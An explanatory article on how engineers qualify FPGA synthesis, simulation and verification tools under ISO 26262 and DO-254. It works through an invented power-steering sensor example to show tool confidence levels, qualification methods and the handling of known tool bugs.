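# Qualification of Design and Verification Tools under ISO 26262 and DO-254

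## What do chip design tools do, and how can a faulty one cause harm?

Tool qualification means producing evidence that a particular engineering tool, in a particular version and use, is reliable enough for safety-related work. It is used in industries where a design error can kill people. ISO 26262 is the main standard for electronics in cars, and DO-254 is the main standard for electronic hardware in aircraft. Both contain rules about the software engineers use to design and check chips, because a fault in that software can lead to a faulty chip.

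Engineers cannot avoid the risk by working without the tools. They write a description of what a circuit should do, and programs turn it into a very large number of connected logic gates. In *Tool Qualification Issues for Airborne Electronic Hardware Programmable Logic Devices*, a Thales study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Fischler, Edel and colleagues (2020) judge that translating the description by hand would introduce many more errors than even an unqualified automatic tool conceivably could.

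### From a requirement to a working chip

This invented example concerns electric power steering, in which a motor adds torque to the driver's and a controller sets the motor's torque using a sensor on the steering column. If the sensor fails, the motor may turn the wheel in a direction the driver did not intend. The carmaker therefore fits two sensors, and logic that cuts the motor's torque when they disagree. Each sensor outputs a number from 0 to 1023, where 512 means no torque. The logic must switch the motor off if the two readings differ by more than 40 on three successive samples.

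Switching off the steering assistance can also be dangerous. Salih and Olawoyin (2020), in *Computation of Safety Architecture for Electric Power Steering System*, warn that a sudden loss of assistance may lead to catastrophic accidents. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, records that Ford reported a torque sensor defect in certain 2008 to 2011 Escape and Mariner vehicles that could remove the assistance while driving, though no design tool caused that defect. The logic can therefore do harm if it fails to switch off the assistance when it should, or switches it off unnecessarily. A real set of requirements is also much longer than one sentence. Becker, Nasser and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System*, applied the early phase of ISO 26262 to such a system and arrived at four safety goals and 125 requirements.

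Suppose the supplier puts the logic into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of logic elements that the buyer configures after manufacture. The steps below follow Fischler and colleagues, who traced the design of two FPGAs for airborne use.

An engineer first uses an editor to restate the requirement in a hardware description language (HDL), which resembles a programming language but describes a circuit. Here the HDL text describes a subtractor, a comparison with 40, a counter that runs to three and a one-bit store for the motor's on/off state. Colleagues review the text, sometimes with a "lint" program that flags risky constructions, such as a stored value with no defined state at power-up. A functional simulator then runs the text against a test bench, a set of input sequences and their expected outputs. For example, the motor should keep running after readings of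 500 and 530, but stop after readings of 500 and 560 occur three times. These early checks mostly catch human error, which is common. Most of the designers whom Fischler and colleagues consulted agreed that an FPGA "never works the first time".

A synthesis tool then translates the HDL into a netlist, the list of gates, storage elements and connections that will carry out the described logic, much as a compiler translates a program into machine code. Engineers can check the netlist by running the same test bench on it in a simulator. They can also use equivalence checking, which mathematically compares two versions of a design to show that they compute the same function. How far this is automated depends on which versions are being compared. Fischler and colleagues found no automated tool for comparing two netlists that different synthesis tools had made independently. *Compliant and efficient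 development of airborne FPGAs and ASICs*, by the tool vendor OneSpin, advertises an equivalence checker for synthesis and other implementation steps on FPGAs. This is the vendor's own claim, but it suggests that projects today can rely on more than simulation.

A place-and-route tool then assigns every element of the netlist to a place on the chip and chooses the wiring between them. The tool also needs a file of timing constraints, which the engineer writes, because signals take time to travel and each value must reach the next storage element before the clock ticks. The tool tries an arrangement, calculates the fastest clock it allows, changes the arrangement in a partly random way, and mostly keeps the changes that help. Two runs on the same netlist can therefore produce quite different layouts unless the engineer saves and reuses the random seed, and checking one layout does not verify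 the next.

Two kinds of tool check the layout's timing. A timing analyser adds up the delays along the signal paths without running the circuit. A timing simulator runs the circuit with the delays included, but it is very slow. Under the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), developers should verify timing across the range of temperatures, supply voltages and manufacturing variation that may affect the chip.

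Finally, a programming tool loads the configuration into the chip, and test equipment feeds the test bench to the real device and compares the outputs with the expected ones. On some chips, engineers can also tap internal signals while the device runs. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Design for airborne electronics* says that simulation gives a far better view of the inside of the design, but that some testing on the target hardware is necessary to confirm that synthesis and place and route translated the design correctly.

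### An inserted error and a missed one

Design tools, such as those for synthesis and place and route, produce output that becomes part of the product, so a fault in one can insert an error. Simulators, timing analysers, equivalence checkers and test equipment are verification tools. They only examine the product, so a fault in one can only leave an existing error undetected.

Suppose the synthesis tool has a fault that discards the highest bit of the subtractor's result. The HDL is correct and passes every simulation. The driver is steering gently to the right and sensor A reads 600, but sensor B is stuck at 80, which corresponds to a hard pull to the left. The difference is 520, or 1000001000 in binary, and dropping the highest bit leaves 8. Since 8 is less than 40, the motor stays on, and a controller that follows sensor B turns the wheel hard left.

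This fault would be easy to miss in testing. It affects only the gaps from 512 to 552, which are 41 of the 983 that should stop the motor. A tester who tried gaps of 41, 100 and 900 would get the right answer each time.

Now suppose a careful tester did include a gap of 520, but the program that feeds the tests to the chip silently skips that case and still reports no failures. The program did not create the chip's missing-bit defect, but it skipped the one test that would have exposed it. Fischler and colleagues treat this kind of omission as serious because a defect that affects only the skipped requirement then goes undetected.

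Timing errors can be harder to notice. Suppose the clock allows 20 nanoseconds for the comparison, and one route on the finished layout needs 21 when the chip is hot. The timing analyser uses the wrong delay for one type of wire and calculates 18. The device passes every bench test at room temperature, but in a hot car the counter occasionally misses a disagreement, at intervals that nobody can reproduce. Fischler and colleagues expect ordinary verification to expose most errors that repeat reliably. They worry more about timing violations, which can be too rare to show up in testing but still frequent enough to matter in operation.

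A faulty design tool can put an error in a chip by itself, though a later check may catch it, whereas a faulty verification tool does harm only if an error already exists. On this basis, Fischler and colleagues rank synthesis and place-and-route tools as the most critical, simulators and test tools as moderately critical, and editors and lint programs as not critical. They add that a faulty simulator will often raise false alarms, and that enough false alarms can mask a real defect.

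Some problems come from tools that work as intended. In one of the two projects that Fischler and colleagues traced, a graphical editor let a designer draw a connecting line that stopped just short of the input it appeared to join. In the same project, compiling the design to a netlist produced more than 10,000 warnings, nearly all of them trivial. Clearing them at up to two minutes each would have taken months, so the engineers scanned the list for ones that seemed substantial. Evidence that a tool translates correctly would not have helped with either problem, so the study recommends that any guidelines for qualifying tools also cover the pitfalls of their user interfaces.

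### The two standards and who enforces them

The International Organization for Standardization published the first edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, in 2011. It covered electrical and electronic safety systems in series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. A second edition replaced it in 2018. The standard adapts IEC 61508, which is older and more general, to road vehicles (Conrad, Sandmann and Munier, *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262*, 2011). Just before ISO 26262 was published, the National Academies described it as a voluntary standard to guide carmakers and their suppliers in devising their own processes.

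Engineers who follow ISO 26262 give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. According to slides from the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre, the rating depends on three factors: how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the driver could control the outcome. The rating does not depend on the failure rate of components, in contrast to IEC 61508.

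In the steering example, a motor that turns the wheel against the driver might well rate D. The rating for a sudden loss of assistance depends heavily on whether an ordinary driver could still steer, and Salih and Olawoyin think the standard's definition of controllability is not mature enough to settle the rating. They propose tying torque ranges to the controllability classes. The dispute also matters for tools, because the ASIL affects how much evidence a project needs when it has to qualify one.

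RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, developed DO-254 with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the equivalent text as ED-80. Both versions date from April 2000. If the same comparison logic guarded a motor that moves part of an aircraft's wing or tail, DO-254 would apply, and the logic's design assurance level (DAL) would depend on what its failure could do to the aircraft. DAL A applies when a failure would be catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What is safety-certifiable avionics hardware that meets Design Assurance Levels (DAL)?* (2016) describes DAL B as a hazardous condition with some loss of life, DAL C as a major one with likely serious injuries, DAL D as a minor one, and DAL E as no effect on the aircraft's operation or the pilot's workload. The automotive levels run in the opposite order, so the strictest levels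 are ASIL D and DAL A.

RTCA cannot approve aircraft, so DO-254 gets its force from circulars in which regulators accept it as a way to show that a design meets the airworthiness rules. The FAA issued one in 2005 and replaced it in October 2022. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already published a matching text, *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), which the two agencies developed together. Both texts describe DO-254 as an acceptable means of compliance "but not the only means". A manufacturer may propose another route, but under the European text it must then show an equivalent level of safety and obtain EASA's approval. The circulars apply to hardware at DAL A, B and C, with fewer objectives at C, and manufacturers need not use them at D.

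The manufacturer describes its approach in a Plan for Hardware Aspects of Certification and submits it to the authority. Designated engineering representatives, whom the FAA authorises to judge compliance on its behalf, do much of the agency's share of the work. They have discretion in their judgements. For example, Fischler and colleagues note that a representative may take a large number of defects during final verification as a sign that others remain undiscovered.

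ISO 26262 has no such chain of approval. Assessors from inside or outside the company judge whether a project has followed the standard, and certification bodies such as TÜV SÜD issue certificates for products and tools.

### Assessing a tool, qualifying it and buying a certificate

Engineers assess a tool before they qualify it. They identify the tool and its version, state what they use it for, and work out what a fault in it could do and whether anything else would catch the resulting error. Under ISO 26262 they express the result as a tool confidence level, and under DO-254 they follow a flow chart. Under either standard, they may conclude that the tool needs no qualification.

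If a tool needs qualification, the qualification covers a specific version in a specific use. A simulator may need no qualification when a team uses it to look for early mistakes, but a good deal when the team offers its results to a regulator as proof. Qualification should also apply to individual programs rather than a whole suite. The teams that Fischler and colleagues followed had the same two vendors' suites for both chips but chose different programs from them for the same step, and Fischler and colleagues call it counterproductive to treat a suite as one tool.

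A vendor's certificate is an outside body's statement about the vendor's product. An article in Semiconductor Engineering warns that these certificates vary widely, though the article has a commercial interest, as it ends by directing readers to OneSpin's website. In some cases the certifier has only reviewed documents supporting the claim that the tool needs no qualification. In others it has evaluated the vendor's development process, reviewed its testing and even inspected its premises. A thorough certificate can save a project most of the qualification work, but the project must still show that the certificate covers its own use of the tool, because the ratings depend on the use.

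Both standards let a project either check a tool's output or establish that the tool is trustworthy. The ISO 26262 clause on tools, as Conrad and colleagues summarise it, applies when safety work relies on a tool functioning correctly and nobody fully examines or verifies the relevant outputs. Under DO-254, a project does not need to qualify a tool if it verifies the tool's output by separate means, which the standard calls independent assessment. The FAA adds that the applicant should justify that the assessment covers enough of the output.

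Checking the synthesis tool's output becomes less attractive as the design grows. A computer can try the comparison on all of the million or so possible pairs of readings from the two steering sensors, which would certainly expose the missing bit. Trying every run of three successive pairs on the complete circuit would mean about 10<sup>18</sup> cases, or some 36,000 years at a million per second. Engineers get around this by testing the comparison and the counter separately, or by equivalence checking, but the steering logic is tiny, unlike the two chips in the FAA study. On a large design, testing always covers only a sample of cases, and the project has to argue that the sample is good enough. A project that prefers to trust the synthesis tool has to argue from evidence about the tool instead, and the vendor may be the only one who has much of that evidence.

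## How does ISO 26262 decide how much confidence a tool needs?

Under clause 11 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018), engineers give a tool two ratings, one for its impact and one for error detection, and use them to look up its tool confidence level (TCL) in a table. Tools at TCL1 need no qualification, but those at TCL2 or TCL3 do.

### Describing the use

*The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) lists what engineers must determine before they rate a tool: its identity, its configuration, its use case, the environment it runs in, the highest ASIL involved, and the methods they would use to qualify it. Bagnara is a professor at Parma and chief technology officer of a company that sells a checker for C code.

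Suppose the steering logic from the earlier example carries ASIL D. The entry for the synthesis tool might state that version 7.1 runs on a particular release of Linux, is set to optimise for speed, and translates the HDL text of the disagreement logic into a netlist for the FPGA.

The settings belong in the entry because they can change what the tool does. Bagnara gives the example of C, whose 1999 standard leaves 112 points of behaviour for each compiler to define. With at least two choices at each point, there are more than 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> possible dialects. A checking tool set up for the wrong dialect examines a different program from the one the compiler builds.

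The ASIL has no effect on the TCL, only on which qualification methods the standard recommends if the tool needs them.

### Rating impact and detection

Tool impact (TI) has two values. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch assign TI2 if a failure of the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product or leave such a fault undetected, and TI1 otherwise.

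A program for planning the team's holidays would get TI1, but few engineering tools do. Wildmoser and colleagues rate even a program that compresses files for a release TI2, because it could corrupt the product files that pass through it. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* rates synthesis, simulation, placement and verification tools TI2. (Siemens sells such tools.) The rating also does not distinguish between inserting an error and hiding one, although the Thales study for the FAA ranked tools largely on that basis.

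Tool error detection (TD) expresses how confident the engineers are that they would prevent a tool malfunction or detect the wrong output it causes. TD1 means high confidence and TD2 means medium confidence. TD3 covers all other cases, including those where the level of confidence is unknown. The confidence can come from anywhere in the development process, such as a later step with another tool or a review by a colleague. Engineers can also prevent some malfunctions by restricting how they use the tool, for example by banning an HDL construct that it handles badly.

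The two ratings give the TCL as follows:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

At TI1 the result is always TCL1, so the engineers need not rate detection at all.

The name "confidence level" causes some confusion. Siemens describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, meaning the confidence that engineers already have in the tool as they use it. Bagnara describes it as low, meaning the confidence that they need to establish in the tool itself. Both agree that a TCL1 tool needs no qualification. Siemens also warns against treating the levels as grades, since some people assume that a TCL2 tool must be safer than a TCL1 tool because it has been through more work.

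### A synthesis tool with and without an equivalence check

The synthesis tool for the steering logic is plainly TI2, since it could insert the missing-bit fault described earlier.

To rate TD, the engineers first need a list of ways the tool could fail. Wildmoser and colleagues suggest using a technique from HAZOP, a hazard analysis method. The analyst combines guide words such as "too few" or "wrong" with each part of the tool's output. For a netlist, "too few" connections would include the missing bit. A "wrong" storage element might be one that holds the motor's on/off state and powers up with the wrong value.

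Suppose the project runs an equivalence checker and gate-level simulation after synthesis. The equivalence checker compares the netlist with the HDL text, so it should expose the missing bit regardless of the test cases chosen. Gate-level simulation runs the engineers' test bench on the netlist and can expose the wrong power-up state, which an equivalence check may not cover. If the engineers can match every failure on their list to a check that would very probably catch it, they can argue for TD1. The synthesis tool is then at TCL1 and needs no qualification.

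The argument depends on how the engineers carry out the checks. If they rerun synthesis to fix a late timing problem and do not repeat the equivalence check, the earlier check does not cover the new netlist. They must also follow up any part of the comparison that the checker could not complete.

Without the equivalence check, simulation exposes the missing bit only if the test bench includes one of the 41 sensor gaps it affects, out of the 983 that should stop the motor. If a tester picks three of the 983 at random, the chance of missing the fault is about 88%. It falls to about 12% with 50 gaps and about 1.4% with 100.

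Clause 11 sets no numerical threshold for converting these figures into a TD rating. Three gaps would hardly justify even medium confidence. A hundred may not justify high confidence, because the 1.4% applies only to this particular fault. A synthesis fault that affected a single gap would go undetected in the same hundred tests about nine times out of ten. The engineers do not know in advance which fault they are looking for, so they have to judge how well the test bench would find faults they have not anticipated.

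For a circuit this small, they could instead test the comparison exhaustively and the remaining parts separately, and still argue for TD1 without an equivalence checker. They could not do this on a large design and would have to choose between TD2 and TD3. The synthesis tool would then be at TCL2 or TCL3, and the project would have to qualify it even though the tool had not changed.

### Rating the equivalence checker

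If the project keeps the equivalence checker, it has to rate the checker too. The checker cannot introduce errors into the netlist, but it could report a match where there is none, so it is TI2.

Gate-level simulation is then the only step left that might reveal the checker's mistake, and it has the same coverage gaps as before. On a large design, the checker is therefore rated TD2 or TD3, and the project must qualify it instead of the synthesis tool.

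TD depends on whether the engineers would prevent or detect a malfunction in the checker. Harm requires the synthesis tool to make an error and the checker to miss it, which may well be very unlikely, but the rarity of synthesis errors doesn't help the engineers detect a broken checker. To do that, they could give the checker a netlist containing a deliberate error before each run and confirm that it reports a mismatch. This would catch a checker that had stopped comparing altogether, but not one that mishandled a particular kind of circuit.

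*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes how developers classified a similar tool, which uses mathematical methods to look for violations of a requirement. They decided that detecting violations was the use that mattered, and qualified the tool by running it on a set of test cases.

The same version of the equivalence checker could get a different rating for another use in the same project. An engineer might also use it to compare two drafts of the HDL while tidying the code. If the project later verifies the final HDL in full without relying on those comparisons, the engineer can argue for TI1 for that use.

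For this reason, Siemens objects to claims that a tool has "achieved" a certain TCL. A vendor might rate its synthesis tool TCL1 assuming that its own equivalence checker always runs after it. A customer who buys only the synthesis tool and relies on simulation cannot use that rating. Siemens warns that even a slight difference between the certified flow and the customer's will void the certification. Clause 11 therefore has a separate subclause on the validity of a predetermined TCL, meaning one determined outside the project. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) places full responsibility for qualification on the tool's user, even when the supplier provides much of the evidence.

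### Analysing a whole tool chain

Real projects use dozens of tools, and a check made with one tool may affect the rating of several others. The Munich company Validas and the chip maker Infineon developed a method for analysing the tools together, which Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues (2012) describe in *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*. They point out that ISO 26262 is unusual in making such an analysis worthwhile. Under the older IEC 61508, engineers classify each tool in isolation, and a tool in the most critical class always needs qualification.

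The analysts first list every tool, each use of it, and the files that pass from one use to the next. They then rate the TI of each use. For each TI2 use, they list the potential errors, look for something in the process that would prevent or detect each one, and estimate the TD. A program then calculates the TCLs. The worst-covered error determines a use's rating, and the worst-rated use determines the tool's rating.

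The program also checks the model for mistakes. For example, it flags any claim that one step would detect another step's errors if no file carries data from the earlier step to the later one. It also flags any high TD rating without a written reason.

Slotosch and colleagues describe a small tool chain for testing software. An automation tool takes the product's source code, adds a test program, has a compiler build both, and compares the results with expected values. If the compiler mistranslates the product, the comparison will very likely fail. If it mistranslates the test program, the test may stop working properly, and an error in the product could go undetected. The same compiler can therefore have one potential error with a good check and another with none, and the unchecked error determines its rating.

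They then applied the method to a real chain of 37 tools used to develop automotive software that works closely with the hardware. They followed the 2011 edition of the standard, which used the same three ratings, and found 136 separate uses of the tools. The developers who used the tools every day reviewed the model, rejecting some of the proposed checks and adding others. In the existing process, 11 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3 and would have needed qualification. After the team added more checks and restrictions, 10 of them moved to TCL1 and one remained at TCL2.

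The analysis took between half a day and five days per tool, with an average of two. For comparison, the researchers tried a ready-made classification from earlier literature. It gave ratings for 25 of the 37 tools within an hour but left 12 needing qualification, which would take 120 days at an assumed ten days each. They estimated 60 days for their own method, with two days for each of the 25 tools and ten days for the one that still needed qualifying.

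This saving is uncertain. The 60 days exclude the 12 tools that the ready-made scheme could not classify, and analysing all 37 would take 84 days. The calculation also omits the time engineers spend on the added checks in every later project. However, the researchers say that a qualification may take much longer than ten days if no vendor offers a ready-made kit, which would favour their method.

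More importantly, the study counted ratings and did not measure how many tool errors the added checks caught. Most of these checks were what the researchers call "quick wins", such as asking a user to read a log of every compiler call and confirm that the options were right. A person can do this reliably for a short log but may only skim a long one, as engineers in the Thales study did with their 10,000 warnings. Such a check may therefore deserve a lower rating than it gets in a report.

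### How much is left to judgement?

Siemens calls the TD rating subjective, and the Munich work by Wildmoser and colleagues supports this. They say the standard specifies what an evaluation report must contain but largely leaves open how to produce it. They warn that, without a systematic method, the list of potential failures will depend on the analyst's experience and biases. If the analyst overlooks a failure, nobody looks for a check against it, and the rating can be better than it should be.

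The 37-tool study also provides limited evidence that the choice of method can change the result. Twelve tools needed qualification under the ready-made classification, but only 11 did under the researchers' own analysis before they added any checks, even though that analysis covered more tools. The two methods must have disagreed about at least one tool. Slotosch and colleagues did not ask a second team to apply their method to the same chain, so the study cannot show how much two competent teams would differ.

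Some features of the procedure limit this freedom. TI2 and TD3 are the defaults, so engineers have to argue for a better rating. Bagnara also lists a confirmation review by an independent party as part of the process. A reviewer can reject an argument that rests on three test cases. But if an engineer says that a hundred cases give high confidence and a reviewer says medium, the clause has no figure that would settle the disagreement.

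### Does every tool have to be TCL1?

That freedom matters most when a team has already decided what rating it wants. In a Semiconductor Engineering article, the tool vendor Synopsys argues that the goal of clause 11 is a development flow in which engineers have high confidence that their tools neither introduce errors nor fail to detect them. It calls the common belief that every tool should reach TCL1 a misconception. A tool at TCL2 or TCL3 is acceptable in such a flow if the project qualifies it. A Semiconductor Engineering notice for a white paper on the same clause similarly describes the aim as classifying tools accurately for their specific use.

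A tool rated TCL1 does not need to be qualified. Slotosch and colleagues treat this as a legitimate way to save money, and Siemens accepts that a project with enough checks in its flow can reasonably rate its tools TCL1. Siemens adds that a tool vendor will find it hard to claim TD1 without solid evidence. Synopsys and Validas both have a commercial interest, since Synopsys offers its customers assessment results that they can use for qualification and Validas developed the software for analysing tool chains.

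Synopsys has the better reading of the clause. If every tool had to reach TCL1, the table would not need its other two levels, and the rules on qualification would never apply. A team can still aim for TCL1 if it gets there by improving its checks. Adding an equivalence check to the steering project, for example, makes a synthesis error less likely to reach the car. Relabelling a thin set of simulations as "high confidence" would also produce TCL1 in the report, but it would not make the car any safer.

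Even when a team rates its tools honestly, it can choose between checking a tool's output and qualifying the tool. A check examines the netlist that will go into the product, whereas qualification relies on evidence from other inputs. But the team has to repeat the check every time it uses the tool, and the case for TCL1 no longer holds if somebody drops the check to meet a deadline. Slotosch and colleagues note that qualified tools can let a team remove some checks and restrictions. They think the best balance depends on the number and size of a tool's uses and will differ between companies.

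### The third edition

ISO is revising the standard. Its catalogue lists a twelve-week ballot on the new draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, starting on 14 October 2026. ISO closed comments on a second working draft on 3 March 2026.

The publication date is less clear. In *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), the consultancy Omnex did not expect the draft to reach this ballot until the last quarter of 2027, with publication in the second quarter of 2028. The catalogue entry is more direct evidence of the ballot date, and it suggests that Part 8 is about a year ahead of that forecast. UL Solutions, in *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024), advised readers not to expect a release before 2027.

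The scope of the new Part 8 still includes confidence in the use of software tools, and neither the catalogue entry nor the two companies' previews mentions a change to the clause. UL Solutions expects the main additions on machine learning to concern Part 6, which covers the development of software for the car itself. The draft also exempts systems already under development when the new edition comes out, so some projects will probably keep using the 2018 clause for years.

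## What evidence qualifies a tool under ISO 26262?

Clause 11 offers four ways to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3. A project can cite the tool's earlier use, evaluate how the vendor develops it, test it (which the standard calls validation), or choose a tool that the vendor developed according to a safety standard. How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the ASIL and the TCL. The table below merges the two tables of the 2011 edition, as reproduced in TÜV SÜD's 2013 slides, *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*. "++" means highly recommended and "+" means recommended.

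| Method | ASIL A or B | ASIL C, TCL2 | ASIL C, TCL3 | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Increased confidence from use** | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| **Evaluation of the tool's development process** | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| **Validation of the tool** | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| **Development in accordance with a safety standard** | + | + | ++ | ++ |

The methods the standard prefers for TCL2 and TCL3 differ only at ASIL C. At ASIL D, the preferred methods are therefore the same whether a set of simulations gives medium confidence or less.

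Bagnara lists the same marks for TCL3 at ASIL C and D in the 2018 edition. For TCL2, Siemens reports that the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends development in accordance with a safety standard. However, *ISO 26262 Support Program*, a page by the compiler vendor TASKING, still marks that method "++" (highly recommended) for TCL2 at ASIL D. The page doesn't name the edition it refers to.

None of the methods is compulsory. Under ISO's rules for reading such tables, a team picks an appropriate combination and should prefer the more highly recommended methods. It must give a rationale for its choice, even if it uses only one method. A team could in principle qualify a tool for ASIL D on its use history, but it would have to explain why it didn't use the two more highly recommended methods.

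The team writes a qualification report whichever methods it chooses. According to the Validas tutorial *Tool Validation* (Wildmoser, 2013), the report includes the tool's identity, configuration and environment, and the highest TCL and ASIL that the qualification covers. It also lists the people who did the work, their methods and results, and any constraints or malfunctions they found.

### Increased confidence from use

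The team must show that earlier use of the tool resembles its own. TÜV SÜD asks for the same purpose and use cases, a comparable environment, an unchanged tool specification, enough data on how long and how often people used the tool, and a systematic record of known errors. For the synthesis tool, a supplier might document five earlier FPGA projects that used version 7.1 with the same settings, the number of synthesis runs in each, and every tool error the engineers reported. A statement that the company has used the tool successfully for ten years would not be enough, because those years probably span several versions and engineers may not have recorded the errors.

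The method's practical weakness is that a long history of use may contain little that matches the new project, because, as TÜV SÜD notes, tools often change and use cases differ.

A tool's use history misses faults that nobody noticed. If an earlier product contained the missing-bit fault, but its two sensors never disagreed by one of the 41 affected amounts, the history would show a successful project. It also contains no evidence about features that earlier projects did not use.

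### Evaluating how the vendor builds the tool

In a process evaluation, an assessor uses a suitable national or international standard to judge how the vendor specifies, reviews, tests and changes the tool. The result is an assessment report. Customers can rarely do this themselves, because it requires auditing the vendor and, as TÜV SÜD points out, auditing it again for new versions of the tool.

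Development in accordance with a safety standard requires more of the vendor, who has to treat the tool itself as safety-related software and produce the corresponding requirements, reviews and test records. However, according to a footnote to the tables, no safety standard is fully applicable to software tools, so the vendor selects a relevant subset of a standard's requirements. The footnote's examples are ISO 26262 itself, IEC 61508 and DO-178, the aviation software standard.

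A synthesis tool running on a server has no driver who could control a malfunction, and the harm it could do depends on what its customers build, so the usual method of assigning an ASIL does not suit it. The rules on tracing requirements or reviewing code apply to tools much better. Because vendors can select which requirements to apply, one could leave out an awkward requirement, so a customer needs to see which ones the vendor applied. In 2013 TÜV SÜD wrote that no vendor had yet developed an automotive tool in full compliance with ISO 26262.

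Both methods examine the tool's development process and can miss errors that the developers made despite it. Siemens considers development to a standard only indirect evidence because an audit can establish that a process exists but can't guarantee that anyone followed it. The Siemens author, a former quality engineer, recalls that defects came mainly from people not following the process. Siemens qualifies its own tools by validation, so it has an interest in this argument, but the objection is reasonable and applies at least as much to process evaluation. Even a team that follows every step can misread a rule of the HDL and repeat the mistake in the specification, code and tests, so that the tests accept a wrong netlist.

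### Validating the tool

Engineers validate a tool by running it on inputs for which they know the correct result. They have to show that the tool meets its specified requirements, analyse the errors they find, and examine how the tool reacts to abnormal operating conditions. Bagnara adds that they must do this in the user's environment, with the exact configuration used in production. Validation suits tools that a project did not build itself, and *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* chose this method because it used an existing tool.

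Tests of the product may not reveal a tool's errors. Bagnara shows this with a short C function. A single test executes every line of the source, but when the compiler optimises the function for speed, it adds branches to the machine code that the test never reaches. He reports that tests that cover every decision in critical source code may cover only 50% to 80% of the decisions in the compiled code. A synthesis tool also restructures what it translates, so product tests can miss logic that the tool created.

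Validation misses faults that no test triggers, and it depends on correct expected results. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) tests model checkers, which search a design exhaustively for violations of a requirement. It runs combinations of language features and compares the results with those of Simulink, a widely used modelling and simulation environment. The paper treats Simulink's results as correct, although it also cites several projects that develop methods for finding bugs in Simulink. The comparison would not reveal an error shared by a checker and Simulink.

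### Why the recommendations change with the ASIL

The tables don't include reasons for their marks, but the methods' weaknesses suggest one. Use history depends on users having noticed the tool's errors, and a synthesis tool can produce a wrong netlist without any warning. When a single unnoticed error could kill someone, it makes sense to look for errors with deliberately difficult tests rather than wait for users to find them. Development to a safety standard also covers parts of the tool that few users exercise and holds the vendor to stricter requirements than an ordinary process evaluation does.

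Other committees have weighed the evidence differently. Conrad, Munier and Rauch report in *Qualifying Software Tools According to ISO 26262* that IEC 61508 places a high value on confidence from use, and that its first edition highly recommends tools with a history of use as an alternative to certified tools at all four safety levels. The 2009 draft of ISO 26262 also favoured use history and process evaluation for TCL2 tools up to ASIL D, but the committee changed this before publication.

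### Qualifying the synthesis tool for ASIL D

Suppose the steering logic is now a small block in a large motor-control chip. The supplier has no equivalence checker and runs so few gate-level simulations that the synthesis tool is rated TD3 and therefore TCL3.

The standard highly recommends two methods here, validating the tool and developing it to a safety standard. In this example, the vendor did not develop the tool to a safety standard, and the supplier cannot redevelop a tool it bought. The supplier therefore relies mainly on validation, supported by an outside body's evaluation of the vendor's process.

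MathWorks combined the same two methods in 2009 for a program that generates C code and another that verifies it, both at TCL2 under the draft standard. TÜV SÜD assessed the development process by extending an existing IEC 61508 assessment, according to Conrad and colleagues, who worked for MathWorks and TÜV SÜD. For the verifier, MathWorks reused tests from its aviation qualification kit.

The supplier can base its validation suite on Wildmoser's tutorial. The supplier starts with the potential failures that no later check would reliably catch, such as the missing bit and the wrong power-up value. It then lists the tool features the project needs. Wildmoser advises keeping this list short. In his example, a compiler needs qualification only for simple arithmetic and function calls, because the program it compiles contains nothing else. Similarly, the supplier might scan its HDL text, find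 40 constructs, and ban all others.

The simplest tests use one construct at a time. An exhaustive test of the subtractor on its own exposes the missing bit if the tool always drops it.

The tool might drop the bit only when it speeds up the circuit by merging a subtraction with the comparison that follows. Wildmoser therefore asks for at least one test for each meaningful pair of constructs, and one test that contains every construct. Forty constructs form 780 pairs, which is manageable, and 9,880 groups of three. They form more than a trillion combinations of all sizes, too many for the suite to cover. The supplier samples the rest with a program that generates random but valid HDL.

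Engineers also guess where the tool is likely to fail by working backwards from the harm. For example, a tool might lose the top bit of a subtraction because it miscalculates the width of the result. HDL that mixes signed and unsigned numbers, or inputs of different widths, could trigger that error, so the engineers write tests for both cases.

For each test, a script runs the synthesis tool with the production settings, simulates the netlist and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The engineers should derive the expected outputs from the definition of the HDL, because copying them from an earlier run of the tool would preserve its errors. Wildmoser also recommends repeating tests under abnormal conditions, such as too little memory, several runs in parallel or a damaged installation. A tool that runs out of memory could do harm if it writes half a netlist and reports success instead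 of stopping with an error.

Someone then has to explain every failed test, and many failures may come from a single bug. Wildmoser says his company finds it easy to generate ten million tests but not to analyse a thousand failures.

### Handling known bugs

A tool with known bugs can still qualify if the team can avoid or detect their effects. Wildmoser suggests labelling a tool, or each of its features, green if engineers can use it freely, yellow if they can use it with constraints, and red if they cannot use it safely.

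Suppose the suite shows that version 7.1 drops the top bit when the HDL mixes signed and unsigned numbers in a subtraction. The supplier bans such mixtures and sets its lint program to reject them. The vendor's defect list also records that the tool ignores the power-up value of storage elements written in a certain style. The supplier requires an explicit reset instead and checks for it in the netlist. Both features are yellow. If the tool sometimes dropped a bit for no identifiable reason, no coding rule could prevent the error, and the supplier would have to add a reliable check of the output or use another tool.

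The supplier writes these workarounds into its guidelines for designers because the qualification relies on them. If the vendor later announces another defect, the supplier should also search its finished designs for the affected construct.

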